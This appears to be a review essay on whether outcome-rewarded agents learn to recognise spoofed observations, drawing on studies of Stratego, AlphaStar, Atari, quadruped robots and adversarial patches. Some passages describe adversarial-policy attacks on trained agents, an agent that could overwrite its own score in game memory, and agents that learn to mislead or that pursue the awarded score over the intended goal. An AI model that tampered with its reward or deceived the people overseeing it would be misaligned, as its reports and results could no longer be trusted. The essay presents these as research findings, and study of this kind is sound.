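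Suppose two histories end in the same image of an apricot, but in one of them the agent earlier saw someone hold a photograph up to the lens. The agent bets on whether an edge will appear if the camera moves sideways. The probability of an edge is 0.9 after the history with the photograph and 0.1 after the other. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases must bet the same way in both, so its bet will be wrong for one of them. A wrong bet wins with probability 0.1 when 0.9 was possible, a regret of 0.89 (0.8/0.9). Averaged over the two histories, the agent's regret is at least 0.44.

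Nayebi proves the general version, in which the minimum regret is proportional to how often such confusable pairs and revealing bets come up. If they come up 1% of the time, the minimum regret from confusing them is only 0.0044. An agent within 1% of the best possible performance could therefore still have no memory of the photograph. The theorem supports the argument from beliefs for common spoofs, and confirms that good average performance is weak evidence of how an agent handles rare ones. Nayebi also points out that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test, and he has to exclude evaluations in which one fixed answer, such as always touching the table, is almost always right.

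His bets are about future observations. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) instead considers goals about true states, which is closer to outcome reward. It builds on *General agents contain world models* (2025), which proved that an agent good at a wide enough range of goals has a model of its world encoded in its policy, but didn't show how the agent uses that model. The original proof assumed the agent could see the whole state. Cifuentes extends it to agents that can't, and shows how to estimate from an agent's choices the probability that an action turns one state into another.

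This result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes notes that if the goals were about observations, an agent in such a world could be optimal without knowing anything about what lay behind them, which is a point in favour of outcome reward. But his theorem guarantees only that the agent knows how the world changes, not how the sensors report it. In his proof, the agent makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random, ignoring its observations. He remarks that it can achieve a goal without realising it. So rewarding real outcomes can force an agent to learn about apricots while teaching it nothing about cameras, unless reading the camera correctly makes a difference to the task.

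### Beliefs inside trained networks

In the experiments below, researchers looked inside neural networks to test whether ordinary training produces beliefs about hidden facts, as the argument requires. None of the experiments involves spoofed inputs.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) used meta-training, in which each episode presents a new task from some family and the agent has to work out which one it is facing. They trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, on ten prediction tasks and four tasks of choosing between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The behavior of an ideal Bayesian agent can be calculated for all of these tasks, and the trained networks matched it almost exactly.

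The researchers also learned a mapping between the memory states of the two agents and checked whether it preserved their outputs. The ideal agent could reproduce the network's computation well, but the reverse was not always true. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store unnecessary detail, such as the order in which a coin came up heads and tails when only the totals matter. Untrained networks often matched the ideal agent's memory states about as well as trained ones, probably because a random recurrent network keeps a trace of all its inputs. Finding a belief in a network's memory is therefore weak evidence that training put it there, and the match in behaviour is more convincing.

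An ideal Bayesian agent is also limited by the range of tasks it trained on. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) observes that such agents act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known. A robot trained where 2% of lenses were covered would initially assume a 2% chance that any lens was covered, even in a building where somebody had covered half of them.

Lambrechts and colleagues studied agents trained on reward in more varied environments. Engineers can build a belief encoder into an agent, as they have for a quadruped robot, but these were general-purpose recurrent networks. In one environment, a sign at the start of a corridor tells the agent whether treasure lies up or down at the far end, so the agent has to remember the sign for the whole walk. The researchers measured how much information the network's memory carried about the correct belief. In a corridor 50 steps long, this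 rose along with the agent's reward, with a correlation of 0.82, and no network with less than 5 bits of information reached the maximum reward. (The most it could have had was about 6.7 bits.)

They then added hidden variables that had no effect on the reward, along with noisy readings of them. The networks' information about these variables fell during training and kept falling after the agent's behaviour was optimal. A network might discard clues about rare spoofs in the same way, because below the threshold in the robot example, whether the lens is covered makes no difference to the best action. The networks did learn to remember the sign in the corridor, but the sign was always accurate, so they never needed to learn to tell when an observation was false.

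Reward doesn't always teach an agent to track even a simple hidden state. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained agents to steer small hidden machines that change state with each symbol they receive. The agent chose about half of the symbols, the rest were random, and the agent earned a reward of 1 if the machine finished in an acceptable state. In one task, the total number of 1s had to be even. The agent saw every symbol, so it could in principle work out the state, and the same kind of network learned to do so perfectly when trained on the right answers.

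Training with reward alone gave much worse results. Allchin tested 103 random machines in which no symbol ever merges two states, so the agent has to track the state from the beginning. For 86 of them, Allchin could not reliably read the state from the trained network, and the same was true for 20 of 50 other machines. This may be because random symbols late in an episode hide how early choices affect the reward, which would make those choices hard to learn from. A robot that gets one reward at the end of a long job might have similar trouble working out which image misled it.

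Most of these agents also earned little, and only 2 of the 106 failures reached 85% of the best possible reward, so high reward without knowledge of the state was rare in this test. Extra evidence helped in a counting task with five states, where Allchin gave the agent a second channel that revealed the state one step in ten and showed noise otherwise. The agent then earned 90% of the best possible reward, and the state became much easier to read from its network. This suggests that occasional independent readings could help an agent learn about a hidden lens cover, though Allchin stresses that his agents face no real uncertainty and so don't track beliefs.

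The clearest pictures of beliefs come from networks trained to predict text-like sequences. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on symbols from small random processes with hidden states. With three hidden states, each belief about the current state is a point in a triangle, and in one process the correct beliefs form an intricate fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's activations to the correct beliefs, and the mapped activations formed the same fractal. It emerged gradually during training and disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

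In another process, some beliefs give the same prediction for the next symbol and differ only about later ones. The network still represented these beliefs differently. Distances between its internal representations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95), and matched distances between the next-symbol predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). This is encouraging because a photograph of an apricot and a real apricot can also look the same until the camera moves. But Shai and colleagues used processes with at most five hidden states, and did not test whether the networks use these representations to update their beliefs. The networks also took no actions and had no goals beyond prediction, so the results don't show which hidden states an agent would pursue.

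Later work has extended the finding. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes how a transformer's attention mechanism could build this geometry, and notes that recurrent networks have it too. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) examined a transformer's internal estimates in poker, where the opponents' cards are hidden, and found that a small neural network could read these estimates more accurately than a linear map could.

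*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) studies text that is closer to ordinary language. The researchers used a hidden variable with eight states to steer one language model's writing, then trained a second model on the text. They could read a belief about the variable from the second model, though it was noisier than the ideal observer's. A comparison model that had seen the eight states just as often, but hadn't learned how one leads to the next, came within about 0.08 R² of the second model. Much of what looks like a sophisticated belief may therefore come from recognising the current state after enough text.

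*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) deals with this difficulty by comparing language models with predictors that use only the last few symbols, since such a predictor can do well without any belief about the hidden state. An experiment on spoofing would need a similar comparison. The picture would have to go over the lens long before the decision, so that recent images gave no clue that the lens was covered, and the agent would have to treat the same final image differently depending on whether it had seen the lens being covered.

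## What do game-playing agents learn about misleading observations?

Competitive games are the cleanest test of rewarding agents for true outcomes. The rules determine the winner from the full state of the game, so a player earns nothing for a position that only looks winning. Opponents gain by misleading each other, and they do it often enough that training penalizes players who are fooled. Players also have alternatives to trusting appearances, such as sending out a scout. In self-play, where an agent trains against copies of itself, the deceptions change as the agent improves.

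Deception in games is usually milder than putting a photograph over a camera lens. Each player sees part of the state accurately, and a bluff works by making that part suggest something false about the rest.

### Bluffing in Stratego

In the board game Stratego, players secretly arrange 40 pieces each, then take turns moving. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see what the two pieces are, and the higher rank usually survives. A player wins by capturing the enemy's Flag. The pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways, according to Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*.

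Some evidence about a hidden piece is conclusive. A piece that has moved can't be a Bomb or the Flag, and one that crosses several squares in a single turn must be a Scout. Other evidence depends on how the opponent plays. Suppose an unknown piece advances on a player's Colonel, and one in four of the opponent's unknown pieces is strong enough to beat a Colonel. If strong pieces advance 90% of the time and weak ones bluff by advancing 10% of the time, the probability that this piece is strong is 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.075) = 0.75. If weak pieces bluff 30% of the time, the probability is only 0.5. The observation model therefore has to include the opponent's habits, which the opponent can change. A battle would reveal the piece's rank, but the player might lose the Colonel.

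DeepMind's DeepNash, from 2022, learned Stratego through self-play and won 42 of 50 counted games on the website Gravon. Sokota and colleagues consider this a weak test. Most strong players had left the site by then, and DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness to exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won.

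Sokota and colleagues tested their system, Ataraxos, in 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. They told him that it would not adapt to him, spread the games over three weeks so that he could prepare, and paid him extra for wins and draws. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1.

Ataraxos has a move network, which learned from wins, draws and losses in self-play, and a separate belief network, which predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, it samples possible arrangements of those pieces from the belief network. It tries each legal move against them, uses the move network to play both sides for 40 moves, and becomes more likely to choose the moves that led to better positions.

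Sokota and colleagues trained the belief network on privileged information, the true identities of the hidden pieces, rather than on game outcomes. The network therefore shows that the evidence in a game is enough to support useful inference, but not that outcome reward would produce that inference.

They also measured how much the belief network improves play, using Elo, a rating scale on which a 70-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 60%.

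| Version of Ataraxos | Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Move network alone | 2095 | 2091–2100 |
| Search, with hidden pieces inferred as if the opponent played at random | 2148 | 2108–2188 |
| Search, with the learned belief network | 2218 | 2177–2266 |

The random-play version still uses conclusive evidence, such as a piece having moved. The learned network also draws inferences from the opponent's style of play, which is where bluffs matter. Its 70-point Elo lead is a plausible estimate of how much those inferences help, although the intervals overlap slightly. Elo also doesn't measure how often the network identifies a piece correctly.

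### Inference from winning alone

The move network is better evidence for the hypothesis about outcome reward, because nobody told it what the hidden pieces were. Sokota and colleagues first tested this kind of network, without search or a belief network, in Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces a side and more bluffing. It played 50 games against each of three leading players, all two-time world champions. It beat one 29–17, another 36–12, and Niemeijer 26–21, with the remaining games drawn. A player who assumed every advancing piece was as strong as it seemed would be unlikely to do so well.

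Another experiment suggests that the network makes assumptions about hidden pieces, and that these come from the opponents it trains against. When Sokota and colleagues replaced the learned starting arrangements with random ones during training, the network became much weaker. They attribute this partly to the bad assumptions it had learned to make about its opponents' pieces. (They ran this version only once.)

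In standard Stratego, the network's input includes hand-designed records of which pieces have threatened, fled from or declined to attack which others. It also includes the probability of each possible identity for every hidden piece, assuming random play. The designers had chosen what the network should remember and given it a rough estimate of what the hidden pieces were, so it only had to learn from outcome reward how to use this information.

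A result from another game supports the same conclusion. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained to play a real-time strategy game with hidden information, with rewards only for wins and losses. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Neither score directly measures what the agent inferred about the parts of the game it couldn't see.

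Self-play also determines which bluffs an agent expects. Ataraxos's belief network learned from games between copies of the system, so it estimates what a hidden piece would be if Ataraxos had moved it. Those estimates will be wrong against a human who bluffs more often. Sokota and colleagues randomly disabled parts of the network during training to help it cope with unfamiliar play. They also penalized the search for departing from the move network's choices, to keep it from relying too heavily on its own simulations. Without the penalty, the search exploited quirks of the simulated opponent that real opponents didn't share, and Elo fell to 1733, far below the score with no search at all.

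Ataraxos also learned to mislead. Players told Sokota and colleagues that its pieces were hard to read and that it used some bluffs people consider far too risky. Training rewarded only winning, and misleading an opponent helps an agent win. Rewarding outcomes can therefore make an agent better at fooling others as well as harder to fool.

### AlphaStar and the fog of war

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which players build armies and try to destroy each other's bases. A "fog of war" hides whatever is far from a player's own units, so, as DeepMind (2019) explained, players have to scout to discover crucial information. The version that played on the public server also saw the game through what the AlphaStar team calls a camera, so it had to choose where to look, as a human player does.

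Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's races and ranked above 99.8% of human players. They limited how fast it could act and added delays, and a professional player approved the conditions. It would be hard to play this well while assuming that the hidden parts of the map were empty. But AlphaStar began by imitating human games, so it may have learned to scout from them before it was trained on reward.

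AlphaStar's training also used information that was unavailable to its policy, the part that chooses actions. As in many reinforcement-learning methods, a value estimate trained alongside the policy predicted how the game would end. If the result was better than predicted, training made the recent actions more likely, and if it was worse, less likely. The value estimate used information from the opponent's side as well as AlphaStar's own.

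Suppose the opponent hides a large army in the fog in half of all games, and AlphaStar wins 20% of those games and 80% of the others. A value estimate based only on AlphaStar's view gives a 50% chance of winning every time. After a loss to the hidden army, training attributes a shortfall of 0.5 to AlphaStar's recent actions, though most of it was bad luck. An estimate that also takes the army into account gives 20%, so the shortfall is only 0.2. The variance of these errors falls from 0.25 to 0.16, so training needs fewer games to identify which actions helped.

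The privileged estimate doesn't show the policy where the army is. It leaves the reward unchanged, so on average training favours the same actions as it would without the estimate. If scouting wins games, the policy still has to learn to scout and to interpret what it finds. Robotics researchers use privileged information in training for much the same reason.

In StarCraft, the Sentry unit can also create something close to a true spoof, hallucinations that look like real units to the opponent but do no damage. A player who mistakes them for a real army may retreat unnecessarily or build the wrong defences. There appears to be no published measurement of how AlphaStar responded to these decoys. Its high rank doesn't show that it handled them well if opponents seldom used them. A direct test would present AlphaStar with the same army, real in some games and hallucinated in others, vary its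 opportunities to scout beforehand, and compare its responses.

### Losing to an opponent on the floor

An agent that reliably beats the opponents it trained with can still lose to one that merely looks strange. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied contests between simulated robots. Other researchers had trained the robots through self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion timesteps, mainly by rewarding them for winning. Each robot could sense its own body and the position of its opponent's joints.

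Gleave and colleagues fixed the policy of one robot, the victim, and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victim. The opponent earned a reward for winning. It could not alter the victim's sensors or inspect the victim's network, and it could affect what the victim observed only by moving its own body.

In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. The new blocker fell to the ground and stayed there in a contorted position, yet it won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

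To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by fixing the blocker's observed joint positions at a typical starting pose. If the blocker had been winning by getting in the way, this should have made the runner do worse.

| What the runner observes | Runner's wins against the normal blocker | Runner's wins against the adversarial blocker |
|---|---|---|
| The blocker's real position | 53% | 14% |
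| A fixed, false position | 22% | 99% |

The runner was therefore physically able to win almost every game against the blocker on the floor, and lost because of how it reacted to seeing the blocker. By these figures, a runner would do better without seeing its opponent if more than about 27% of its opponents were adversarial. Accurate information can't hurt an ideal player against a fixed opponent, because the player could always ignore it.

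Blockers that moved at random or lay limp were also strange opponents, but they won less than 1% of games, so the particular poses mattered. The victims in a penalty-shootout game had networks with memory, and they were vulnerable too. The attack was less reliable in humanoid sumo wrestling, where the adversary loses at once if it falls. It learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents against two other victims.

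Nothing was hidden from the runner and its observations were accurate, so this was not a failure to infer a hidden state. The victims had learned responses that worked against the opponents they met in self-play, and that training never included an opponent whose best plan was to lie down. Further training against the adversary protected the victim from it, but Gleave and colleagues could then train a new adversary that won, this time by physically interfering. (Researchers have since used similar attacks to beat strong Go programs.)

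Niemeijer had 20 games to find a weakness in Ataraxos, while the blocker had 20 million timesteps to find one in its opponent. An agent that plays strongly against people, even people trying to exploit it, may still have a weakness that an automated search would find.

### Failing at easier games

Agents can also fail when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) took agents trained on the real scores of Atari video games and tested them on versions altered by overwriting the game's memory as it ran. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Kangaroo, they removed the monkeys and coconuts that can kill the player. In Frostbite, they lined up the moving blocks of ice and held them still, and in Space Invaders they shifted the shields sideways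 by one or three pixels.

About 130 people, none chosen for their skill at games, each practised one of 15 original games for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both the original and the new version. They scored higher on the new version in 13 of the games, often much higher. Scores fell slightly in Bank Heist and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the new version had a different maze.

The agents mostly performed worse when the games were altered. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep-learning agents, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games, and the others lost even more. But IMPALA had started so far ahead of expert humans that its average on the wider set of altered games was still above theirs.

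Delfosse and colleagues blame shortcuts, and Pong is their clearest example. The computer-controlled paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. Agents learned to rely on this paddle to return the ball. When the researchers made it stand still while the ball travelled towards the agent, performance fell, although the ball was still visible. A common tool for showing which parts of an image influence an agent had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which could have persuaded an observer that the agent was following the ball.

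The paddle was in effect a second sensor for the ball, and it was reliable throughout training. An agent that relied on it lost no points, so, like the robot that rarely encountered a covered lens, the agent had no incentive to learn when the sensor would mislead it. Similarly, agents trained on another game, CoinRun, learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been during training, instead of to the coin.

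The evidence for shortcuts is weaker in the other games. A drop in score shows that an agent didn't adapt, which may have several causes. A Freeway agent might have learned to wait for a car to pass, which works only while the cars are moving. People already know that a parked car is safe to walk around, so after a few minutes of practice they have a large advantage over an agent that has only seen moving cars. Unfamiliar images can't be the whole explanation, since agents that received a list of objects instead of raw pixels coped well with changes of colour but still struggled with most changes to the rules. One such design, which uses simple decision trees, lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games.

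In Kangaroo, the problem is instead the choice of reward. The player is supposed to rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys also earns points, and Delfosse and colleagues report that agents put the fighting ahead of the rescue. The agents were pursuing the score that the game actually awards, which is the wrong reward if the goal is the rescue.

### What the rules rule out

The results from Stratego and Generals.io support a limited form of the hypothesis. Agents rewarded for winning can learn to act well when the state is partly hidden and opponents exploit this uncertainty, if similar deceptions occur in training. The rules make this easier than it would be elsewhere. A Stratego player knows exactly which pieces the opponent started with, and a battle always reveals the identity of both pieces involved. A robot looking at an apricot has no complete list of what might be in front of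 its lens, and its other sensors may also be wrong.

The rules also prevent the agent from tampering. AlphaStar can point its camera at the wrong part of the map, but it can't make the camera show a standing base as destroyed. No move in Stratego makes a lost game count as a win. In terms of Everitt and colleagues' diagrams, no path leads from the agent's actions through a corrupted observation to its reward. An agent that wants to win therefore behaves identically to one that wants the signal for winning, so one could not tell from even a perfect record which of them training had produced.

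In the Atari study, Delfosse and colleagues could stop the cars because they had access to the game's memory, which also holds the score. The agents could only use the joystick. If an agent could write to that memory, it could give itself any score without crossing the road, and the "true" score it trained on could be spoofed like any other observation.

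## What do robots trained on real outcomes do when their sensors mislead them?

No set of rules determines whether a robot has succeeded at its task, so engineers who want to reward true outcomes usually train in a physics simulator, a program that computes how objects move and collide. The simulator tracks the exact position of everything in the scene and can compute reward from those positions. It also generates the camera images or depth readings that a real robot would receive, and the policy chooses its actions from these alone. The engineers then copy the trained policy to a physical robot, which doesn't have access to the exact positions.

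### A critic that sees more than the robot

Actor-critic methods train a policy, called the actor, together with a value estimate, called the critic. Only the actor goes onto the robot, so the critic can use privileged information, as AlphaStar's did. Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, used this to train a robot arm to move a block to a place shown in a picture. Training repeats these steps:

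1. The simulator chooses a starting state and a goal, and renders the goal as an image.
2. At each moment it renders the current scene, and the actor picks a movement from the two images.
3. The simulator gives a reward of 1 if the block's true position is close enough to the goal, and 0 otherwise.
4. A buffer stores the true state, the image, the action and the reward together.
5. The critic trains on the stored states and learns to predict the future reward of an action.
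6. The actor trains on the matching images and learns to pick actions that the critic rates highly.

The simulated hand that only seemed to grasp its object would have earned nothing under this reward. When an attempt left the block in the wrong place, Pinto and colleagues also stored the attempt as a success at reaching that place.

The trained policies controlled a real arm, which had to pick up a block, push it forward or move it to a target on the table. The arm succeeded in all 15 attempts, five for each task. When the critic also had to work from images, the arm failed all 15.

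This is only weak evidence about misleading observations. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) points out that each image in these tasks showed almost the whole workspace with nothing in the way, so the actor had little to infer.

A critic that receives only the state can also undervalue checking. Suppose a robot with a memory moves its camera aside to check for the edge of a photograph, sees none, and moves the camera back. The state is the same as before, so the critic's estimate is too, even though the robot now has better reason to trust the image. A critic that also received the robot's history could give different estimates before and after the check.

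### A teacher that knows the ground

Walking robots provide better evidence, because their view of the ground is often wrong. A typical robot uses depth cameras or laser scanners to build an elevation map, which records one height for each spot on the ground. It also has proprioception, which measures its own joints and body motion. The map can show a step before the robot reaches it but is sometimes wrong, while proprioception is more reliable but detects the step only when a foot hits it.

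Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal to walk using both terrain sensors and sensors in its own body. They first trained a teacher policy by reinforcement learning, with 1,000 simulated robots walking in parallel. The teacher received the exact terrain heights, ground friction, contact forces on the feet and any outside pushes. Its reward rose when the body moved at the commanded speed and fell when the robot slipped, knocked its shins or strained its motors. The simulator computed the reward from the true state.

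The researchers then trained a student, the policy that would run on the real robot. The student walked over the same kinds of terrain with only proprioception and a corrupted version of the heights. Training reduced the squared difference between the student's actions and those the teacher would have taken in the situations the student reached. The student also had to reconstruct the true heights and the other privileged information from its internal state, with reconstruction errors weighted half as much as action errors.

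The student never received a reward. It learned to handle a bad map through repeated correction by a teacher with access to the true states, and outcome reward shaped it only through that teacher's example. The study therefore supports the idea that training with access to true states can teach a robot about its sensors. It is less direct evidence that a robot can learn this just by losing reward when it acts on a false observation.

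### How the student weighs the map

The student reads 52 heights around each foot, 208 in all. Miki and colleagues corrupted these by shifting the measured points sideways and adding errors to the heights. Some errors changed at every time step and others lasted for the whole walk. They combined the errors into three conditions:

- a good map with small errors, 60% of the time;
- a map with large offsets at each foot, as happens when the robot misjudges its position or the ground is soft, 30% of the time;
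- a map with such large errors at every point that it was useless, 10% of the time.

The condition could change during a walk. The researchers also divided the terrain into cells and gave each its own false offset, to imitate patches of vegetation or deep snow. The map's reliability therefore varied constantly, and the feet provided evidence of how reliable it was, so the student could do better by learning when to rely on the map.

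The part of the student that combines the two sources is called the belief encoder. It has a recurrent network, which takes the proprioception p, a set of map features l and its own memory h, and produces a provisional summary b′. From this summary it computes a gate α, a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and then the final summary b:

b′, h_new = RNN(p, l, h)

α = σ(gₐ(b′))

b = g_b(b′) + α ⊙ l

Here gₐ and g_b are small networks, σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists item by item. There are 96 map features, each with its own gate value. A value near 1 lets the feature through and a value near 0 blocks it. Since b′ includes what the legs have recently felt, a foot that sinks below the mapped surface can close the gate. Nobody wrote a rule for this. (Some map information also gets in through the recurrent network, so a closed gate reduces the map's influence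 without removing it entirely.)

Miki and colleagues call b a belief state, but a decoder can get only one estimate of the terrain from it, without any measure of how likely that estimate is to be right.

The researchers tested the design by training versions without the gate and versions without memory. The versions without memory failed to reconstruct the privileged information. The gate had a smaller effect. Averaged over ten kinds of terrain, it brought the student's actions about 12% closer to the teacher's when the map errors were small, but only about 4% closer when they were large. On stairs, for example, the difference from the teacher fell from 0.961 to 0.854 with small errors and from 1.438 to 1.387 with large ones. So the gate mainly helps the robot use a good map. The robot's ability to cope with a bad map seems to depend more on memory and on having trained with corrupted heights.

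### Snow, foam and covered sensors

The real maps failed in many ways. A shiny metal floor appeared as a trench. Snow had so little texture that the stereo cameras produced an empty map, and the software filled the gaps with random values. Overhanging branches appeared as tall obstacles. In soft vegetation and deep snow, the map showed the top surface while the legs sank below it. When its feet slipped, the robot estimated its own position wrongly, which distorted the map further.

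Miki and colleagues report that ANYmal did not fall in any of their deployments. It completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike in 78 minutes, two minutes longer than a hiking planner suggests for people, stopping only to swap batteries and reattach a shoe. In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition, four of the robots covered more than 1,700 metres underground through dust, fog and smoke without falling.

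As well as staying upright in snow, the new controller uses its map when the map is good. It reliably climbed steps up to 30.5 centimetres high, while the group's earlier controller, which had no map, began to fail at 20 centimetres. It also walked at 1.2 metres per second on flat ground, twice as fast as the earlier one. Staying upright in snow would not be enough to show that the robot can tell when its map is wrong, because a robot that always ignored its map might do just as well. The earlier controller was already robust outdoors without one.

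The clearest evidence comes from controlled tests in which the researchers used the decoder to display the student's estimate of the terrain:

- **A foam block** looked solid to the sensors, and the robot prepared to step on it. When the foot sank, the estimate dropped to the right height, and it stayed there after the foot had lifted off.
- **A transparent block** was nearly invisible to the sensors. The robot walked as if the floor were flat until it hit the block, and then the estimate rose.
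- **Covered sensors** left the robot with only random noise for a map. It bumped into the first stair, revised its estimate and climbed. On the way down it landed hard on its front feet but kept its balance.

In each case the robot relied on the map, or had no warning, until a foot made contact. It recovered because its feet provided independent evidence and the first mistake was survivable. But Miki and colleagues note that the robot may step off a cliff and fall, because the policy acts as if the ground continues when the map can't show what lies beyond an edge. They suggest that a future version could explicitly estimate its uncertainty and probe the ground with a foot.

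Copying a teacher is a poor way to learn such probing. A teacher that is given the ground's position doesn't need to feel for it, so the student has no examples of probing to copy. Pinto and colleagues found a related weakness when they trained an image-based policy to copy an expert that had access to the full state. Their best version succeeded in 3 of 15 attempts on the real arm, and they suggest that the expert may have relied on information missing from the images. Rewarding the robot itself for outcomes would at least give it an incentive to probe.

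These false observations came from accidental causes such as snow, and nobody chose them to make the robot stumble. Miki and colleagues had also anticipated most of the failures, because they modelled the training noise on problems they often met in the field.

### Learning to walk without the camera

More recent systems work directly from depth images instead of a map. In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Unitree Go2 quadruped to fall back on proprioception when its depth camera becomes unreliable. During training, they sometimes hid the terrain from the teacher policy so that it learned to walk with and without that information. The student policy estimates the terrain features and its uncertainty about them, and a gate shuts off vision completely when the images seem untrustworthy. They trained the gate on labels marking which images they had corrupted.

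Wang and colleagues then tested the student in simulation with stronger versions of the same corruptions: blocked images, large false patches and random noise. Each figure is the percentage of 100 episodes in which the robot crossed the terrain.

| Terrain | Full system | Without the uncertainty estimate and gate | Teacher always saw the terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough flat ground | 100 | 96 | 0 |
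| Uphill | 99 | 79 | 0 |
| Downhill | 100 | 84 | 0 |
| Upstairs | 95 | 73 | 0 |
| Downstairs | 100 | 91 | 0 |

The student in the last column failed every time. Its teacher had never walked blind, so it had no fallback to copy. When a student had a fallback, detecting the corruption added 4 to 22 percentage points. Wang and colleagues left gaps and high platforms out of this test because a blinded robot cannot detect where a gap begins.

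Shutting off vision also discards the parts of the image that are still good. *REDACT* (Kirdwichai, Driskell-Poole and colleagues, 2026) divides the image features into 24 cells and trains each cell to predict the same summary of the whole scene. At deployment, the robot discards cells whose predictions are unusually far from the median of the others. The system trained only on clean depth images but completed 74% of its courses under severe corruption. Policies trained with some kinds of corruption averaged 37% on kinds they hadn't seen. Kirdwichai and colleagues warn that corruption may go unnoticed if it shifts all the predictions together. A photograph that filled the camera's view could do this, because every part of the image would agree with the rest.

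### Moving the camera to defeat a patch

Some researchers have tested deliberate spoofs, though mostly in simulation. One such spoof is the adversarial patch, a printed pattern that an attacker optimises to make a vision system misread a scene. Wu, Yang and colleagues (*Embodied Active Defense*, 2024) trained an agent to respond to these patches by turning its camera. At each of up to four steps, the agent looks at the scene, updates an internal summary, makes a prediction and chooses the next viewpoint.

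Wu and colleagues trained their agent on the true answers, such as whose face was in front of the camera. They could use supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning because their image generator let them calculate how a small camera movement would change the prediction error. They argue mathematically that, under ideal conditions, this training leads to a policy that always picks the view expected to reduce its uncertainty the most. The agent has the same reason to move its camera as the robot that looked for the edge of a photograph.

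In the main task, face recognition, the attacker put a patch covering 8% of the image on a person's face. A dodging attack aimed to stop the system from recognising the person, and an impersonation attack aimed to make it mistake the person for someone else. The attacker knew the details of the system. Wu and colleagues used four standard attacks and designed an adaptive attack against each defence. The table gives the attack success rates over 100 pairs of identities.

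| Defence | Dodging, standard attacks | Dodging, adaptive attack | Impersonation, standard attacks | Impersonation, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98–100% | 100% | 89–100% | 100% |
| PatchZero, trained on attack patches | 6–20% | 69% | 3–27% | 61% |
| Embodied Active Defense | 0–14% | 22% | 3–7% | 8% |

PatchZero locates the patch in a single image and removes it. The adaptive attack succeeded at least 65% of the time for dodging and 38% for impersonation against every rival defence. When there was no patch, the moving agent was 90.5% accurate, compared with 88.9% for the undefended system.

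Extra views alone don't explain this resistance. When Wu and colleagues combined several random views, the strongest standard impersonation attack still succeeded 77% of the time. Training a model on clean images to integrate the views over time cut this to 31%, and also letting it choose its own views cut it to 11%. Adding patches of random noise to the training lowered the rate to 7%. An agent can therefore become much more resistant to spoofs without seeing any in training, provided the spoofs work from only some angles.

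An adaptive attacker with more computing power might do better than 22%. Wu and colleagues optimised the patch against a spread of possible movements because optimising it against the agent's whole sequence of movements would have taken too much memory.

The defence helped less in a driving simulator, where patches on billboards made the system miss nearby vehicles. The detection score was 46.6 without patches. Three attacks lowered it to between 30.6 and 34.2, and the moving camera raised it to about 39, recovering roughly half of the loss.

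### Deciding which sensor to distrust

A patch leaves the camera working properly, but an attacker may be able to falsify a sensor's readings directly. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) studies this in a simulated cart-pole, a standard control problem in which a cart moves back and forth to balance a pole. A wheel encoder measures the cart's position and speed, a camera measures the cart's position and the pole's angle, and an inertial unit measures the cart's acceleration and how fast the pole is turning.

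Software combines these readings into estimates of position, speed, angle and rate of turn. A detector compares each estimate with a prediction based on the previous state and the force applied, and raises an alert when they differ too much. Andersson and Dán use a Bayesian network, a probability model that records which sensors feed which estimates, to work out which sensor is responsible.

Suppose the position and speed estimates both raise alerts, and each sensor has a 1% chance of being under attack. The encoder contributes to both estimates, so an attack on it alone would explain both alerts. Otherwise, both the camera, which affects position, and the inertial unit, which affects speed, would have to be under attack. Before any alerts, that combination is 99 times less likely than an attack on the encoder alone. The estimated probability that the encoder is compromised therefore rises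 quickly, although the real calculation also allows for false alarms and missed attacks.

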